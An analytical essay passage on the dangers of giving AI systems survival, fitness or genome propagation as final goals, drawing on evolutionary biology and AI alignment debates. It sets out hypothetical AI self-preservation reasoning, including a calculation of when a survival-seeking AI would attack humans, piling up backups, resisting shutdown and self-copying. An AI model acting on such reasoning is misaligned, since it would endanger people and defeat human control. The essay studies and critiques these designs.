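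Timing matters in another way. Suppose one AI makes two copies of itself after a year, another makes three after five years, and each shuts down after copying itself. If their copies do the same, the second AI has more offspring, but after five years the first has 32 living descendants and the second has 3. *On geometric mean fitness* (Autzen and Okasha, 2022) treats growth rate and lifetime number of offspring as reasonable measures of fitness, with the better predictor of the winner depending on how crowding limits the population.

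Autzen and Okasha conclude that no measure of fitness is universally correct. Biologists choose one to suit the question they are asking, often by working out which type could resist invasion by mutants once it was common. This works well in biology, but it doesn't help someone choosing a final goal, because an AI that wants only fitness has no further purpose to guide the choice. An AI that wanted fitness as a means to curing diseases could pick whichever measure led it to cure the most people.

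### What has to last

These definitions all count descendants, so they don't suit a singleton that makes no copies. Some biologists and philosophers have proposed alternatives for living things that are hard to count, such as colonies of termites and the fungus they farm. Leigh Van Valen measured fitness by control of energy. Frédéric Bouchard calls one lineage fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for some length of time, which the designer would still have to choose.

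In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) applies the idea of persistence to all life on Earth. Life as a whole has no offspring, but it is a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants), and clades can outlast one another. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, which examines Doolittle's proposal, reminds readers that Godfrey-Smith thinks selection without reproduction is only "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Biologists can leave this dispute open, but a designer would have to take a side, because the sides disagree about whether something that merely lasts has any fitness.

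The levels can also conflict, as they did for the genes, individuals and populations of Lewontin's mice. Doolittle imagines bacteria in a vessel with a steady supply of food. A mutation makes the best growing temperature vary from cell to cell. While the temperature is constant, the mutation is bad for the cells, since some can't grow. But if the temperature starts to change, a clone with this variation is more likely to include survivors. An AI told to favour "the bacteria" would need to know whether that meant the cells or the clone.

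AI systems raise the same problem. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. If such agents run the same model, a designer could treat them as 10,000 individuals, as one individual in 10,000 places, or as the current generation of a lineage that includes next year's model. Stopping one agent would be a death on the first view and a trivial loss on the second.

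Doolittle replaces heredity with identity over time, so something also has to count as remaining the same. Suppose that each upgrade keeps 99% of an AI's design, and the AI counts as surviving if at least 90% is intact. Compared with the previous version, every upgrade is safe, and the AI could change without limit. Compared with the original, the eleventh upgrade is fatal:

0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895

Under the first rule, an AI might become something its designers would not recognise. The second would make it refuse improvements it might need to survive.

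A fitness goal also leaves the environment unspecified, so an AI could raise fitness by changing the surroundings, as Pernar's AI does. In England, dark peppered moths were fitter than pale ones while soot blackened the cities, but not after the air cleared. An AI asked to make the dark moths fit again could burn coal to bring back the soot.

### Tegmark's final goal conundrum

A physicist might avoid these problems by describing the goal in terms of matter. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) argues that a truly well-defined final goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But it isn't clear that time has an end, and an arrangement reached earlier usually wouldn't last.

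Tegmark, like Taylor, thinks that goals in ordinary human language may stop being well defined as an AI learns more. Taylor's example was someone who comes to doubt that souls exist. Tegmark thinks only goals in physical terms are guaranteed to stay well defined. His examples include the universe's computing capacity, its amount of consciousness according to one theory, and an AI's ability to predict the future. Another, inspired by evolutionary fitness, is to maximise the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria.

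Tegmark knows of no goal that is both definable and desirable. He rejects maximising entropy, for instance, because it would lead to a uniform universe in which nothing changes. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so he thinks a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve that goal more fully by eliminating us.

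This seems right for *E. coli*, since the carbon and water in a human body could be made into bacteria. It is less obvious for the version about humans, the only item on his list that requires human bodies, but that version would be a disaster too. Human bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass, so the AI would treat most of the planet, including forests and houses, as material for more bodies. It would also have no reason to let people move around if stacking them took up less room.

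Even this goal is less exact than it looks. Physics doesn't determine whether a corpse, an embryo or a person with heavily edited genes counts as matter in human form. If the designer drew the boundary carelessly, the AI would make whichever borderline case took the fewest resources to produce.

### An AI that values its own survival

An AI that wants only its own continued existence would pay extraordinary attention to small risks. If the chance of destruction is h every year, the chance of lasting T years is

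(1 − h)ᵀ

If an AI's annual risk of being destroyed is 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Cutting the risk to 0.01% raises that chance to 90%, and cutting it to 0.001% raises it to 99%. A woman who drives to a concert accepts a small risk of dying because she likes music. An AI whose only final goal is survival has no other goal that would justify such a risk, so it would keep adding backup sites as long as each one made it even slightly safer.

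People would be one of the risks. Suppose that each year there is a 0.01% chance that they will destroy the AI, and that it faces no other danger. It could eliminate them, but there is a 5% chance that the attempt would fail and they would destroy it. Leaving people alone gives it a 99% chance of lasting 100 years, which is better than the 95% from attacking. Over 1,000 years, leaving them alone gives only 90%. Attacking becomes the better choice once the horizon exceeds

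ln(1 / 0.95) / 0.0001 ≈ 513 years

So a number the designer might have chosen without much thought could determine whether the AI attacks. The calculation leaves out other options, such as moving to another planet or persuading people to trust it, and it assumes the AI no longer needs people to run its power stations.

A loose definition of survival would lead to odder behaviour. If a stored file counts as the AI, its safest form might be a file engraved on some durable material and buried in stable rock. The AI might bury thousands of these files, set up guards and do little else. If only a running program counts, the AI might run as slowly as the definition allowed, because activity uses energy and wears out parts.

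### An AI that values copies of a genome

"Copies" can mean the total number or the share of the population. Readers of Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argued about which of these natural selection favours. One of them described a gene that helps its carriers reproduce but makes everybody reproduce slightly less for each copy in the species. To put numbers on it, let p be the share of carriers, and suppose that each individual leaves the following number of surviving offspring:

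Non-carrier: 1.02 − 0.1p

Carrier: 1.07 − 0.1p

Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone. The population grows by 2% a generation before the gene appears and shrinks by 3% a generation once everybody has it. The gene is completely successful if measured by its share of the population, but it disappears when the species dies out.

An AI that maximised a genome's share of the population could reach 100% by killing every organism without it and keeping ten carriers. One that maximised the total number of copies would want far more than ten, but it wouldn't need organisms to make them. It could fill tanks with DNA and copying enzymes, much as Spiegelman's team copied RNA in test tubes. The goal doesn't require the DNA to build an organism, let alone one that enjoys its life.

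The genome could also be the AI's own code. Lo and Zhao model AI lineages whose members can all fail together, after which humans restore some of them. They study selection rather than goals, but an AI that wanted its lineage to grow would have much the same incentives. Helping people uses up the lineage's resources in normal times, but improves its chances of being restored after a failure if people prefer to restore systems that have helped them. In the model, helping stops being worthwhile if people are too bad at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if the lineage becomes good enough at restoring itself.

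This is probably the most favourable case for people under a survival goal, but it is still precarious. An AI that valued its lineage would have reason to invest in restoring itself, which would make the insurance unnecessary. Lo and Zhao also find that some helpfulness can persist without being enough to keep humanity alive.

### An AI that values the survival of humanity or of life

Making humanity the thing that survives would rule out extermination, but hardly anything else. An AI with this goal would want many isolated settlements, so that no single disaster could reach them all. If ten settlements each had a 1% chance of dying out in a given century, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be

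0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Visitors could carry diseases and dangerous ideas between settlements, so the AI might forbid travel. It would also have reason to ban risky research and remove anyone who might start a war. One person's death would matter only if it affected the survival of the species.

The people in the settlements could be miserable. If misery shortened their lives or made them rebel, the AI would reduce it, but only as far as necessary. Frozen people would be even easier to manage, because they don't fight or get sick. If frozen people count as humanity surviving, the best plan might be to keep people frozen and well guarded. A designer could add requirements that people be awake, free to travel and not in constant pain. These are sensible additions, but each comes from an idea of what makes life good rather than from survival itself. Maximising humanity's *fitness* wouldn't help, since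 Pernar had already recognised that this could turn the solar system into computing hardware.

Life in general is the easiest of these to preserve. Doolittle thinks life on Earth is so diverse that it is now unreasonable to expect humans to extinguish every other species. An AI devoted to life might therefore leave us alone, or it might decide that we were using material that hardier organisms could use. It would probably send microbes to other planets, and it could replace a rainforest with bacteria if they were more likely to last. Doolittle suggests that life has lasted partly because most organisms are edible by some other organism. If so, the AI would have a reason to spread predators and parasites too.

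### Survival as a requirement beside other values

Many of these results come from maximising survival. A designer could instead treat it as a minimum requirement, so that the AI pursues other values V but considers only plans that leave humanity a good enough chance:

maximise E[V] subject to P(humanity survives for T years) ≥ p

Three invented plans illustrate the difference. The last column gives the value of people's lives if humanity survives. If it doesn't, their value is counted as zero.

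| Plan | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Value of people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bunkers | 99.9% | 1 |
| A careful, open society | 99% | 50 |
| A reckless, exciting society | 90% | 60 |

An AI that maximised survival would choose the bunkers. One that maximised expected value alone would choose the reckless society, which scores 54 against 49.5 for the careful one. One that maximised expected value but required at least a 95% chance of survival would choose the careful society.

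This solves several problems. The AI can stop adding defences when humanity is safe enough and use the remaining resources for something people enjoy. Survival can be defined less precisely, because keeping people frozen would meet a loose definition but score badly on V. Since the requirement concerns humanity, it gives the AI no reason to resist being switched off unless that would endanger humanity.

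It leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because somebody still has to specify V, which was the task that survival was supposed to replace. Setting the threshold also requires a judgement about how much safety is worth, and a small change can have large effects. At 99.5%, only the bunkers would qualify. If a disaster left no plan above the threshold, the AI would need another rule. The obvious one is to choose the safest plan, but that would make the AI a survival maximiser again in an emergency.

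A well-chosen V already gives an AI a strong reason to keep humanity alive, since people have to exist to live well. A survival requirement is therefore most useful as protection against mistakes in V, such as overrating excitement. That is a good use of survival in an AI's goals, and probably the most defensible one.

### Selecting for fitness does not make it the goal

A designer might hope to avoid specifying the goal by letting AIs compete and keeping the survivors. Humans are the best evidence about what such a process produces. Selection favoured reproduction in our ancestors for an enormous period, yet people use contraception. Tegmark explains that we feel loyal to our emotions and not to the genetic "goal" behind them, which we find rather banal now that we understand it. Developers also shape AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour, so researchers debate what the human case implies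 for AI.

Nate Soares (2022) argues in *humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people don't treat genetic fitness as their goal. He asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximiser would think this a wonderful offer. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that sperm banks have to pay donors, and that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. It also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other machinery and prevents all disease. Many parents would be delighted, which suggests that they care about their children and not about the genes. The supplement warns that an AI trained to be friendly might likewise pursue something that only resembled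 friendliness during training.

Cannell thinks this misreads humanity's spectacular evolutionary success. By his estimate, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually led animals to abandon reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out, and there are none. Contraception hasn't ruined humanity so far, as Cannell says, but a species' numbers are poor evidence of what its members want. A reader pointed out that cattle exceed humans in total body mass, and nobody thinks cattle are trying to do so. The two sides also measure success differently, since Cannell counts copies of a gene while his main critic looks at the gene's share of the population.

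In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target of evolution. When a breeder selects pale moths, the target is paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly the breeder favours it. The targets of natural selection keep changing, whereas developers can keep a training target fixed. Sotala adds that people limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and that foragers had fewer children than farmers, for whom children were an asset. On this view, people still pursue most of what selection made them want, which is weak evidence that a well-trained AI would keep its goals too.

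The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, finds some truth on both sides by separating two steps. Selection first had to break fitness down into simpler goals, such as food, safety, status and parenting, and then make people care about those goals. The second step went fairly well. Dynomight scores modern people on how much they still pursue seven such goals, and the average is 8.2 out of 10, though the scores are admittedly made up. The first step went much worse. One Dutch man may have fathered 1,000 children by donating sperm, and hardly anybody copies him, as people would if they really wanted to spread their genes.

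The dispute is mainly about whether an AI will keep the goals its developers intend. But the two sides largely agree that evolution doesn't tend to produce minds that have fitness as their goal, which matters more to someone who wants to give an AI that goal. Soares says that humans don't maximise fitness, and Sotala sees no reason to expect that minds produced by evolution would. Even Cannell thinks that making people consciously pursue only fitness would probably have been a stupid design. Competition among AIs would probably produce attachments to whatever helped them win, such as pleasing customers or writing short answers, and the survivors might keep those attachments after they stopped being useful.

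Selection could also undermine a perfectly specified goal. dynomight worries that if AIs share ideas with one another, messages like "Copy your code to more servers!" will spread furthest, whatever goal the developers chose. An AI might then spend its time copying itself even if survival was never its goal.
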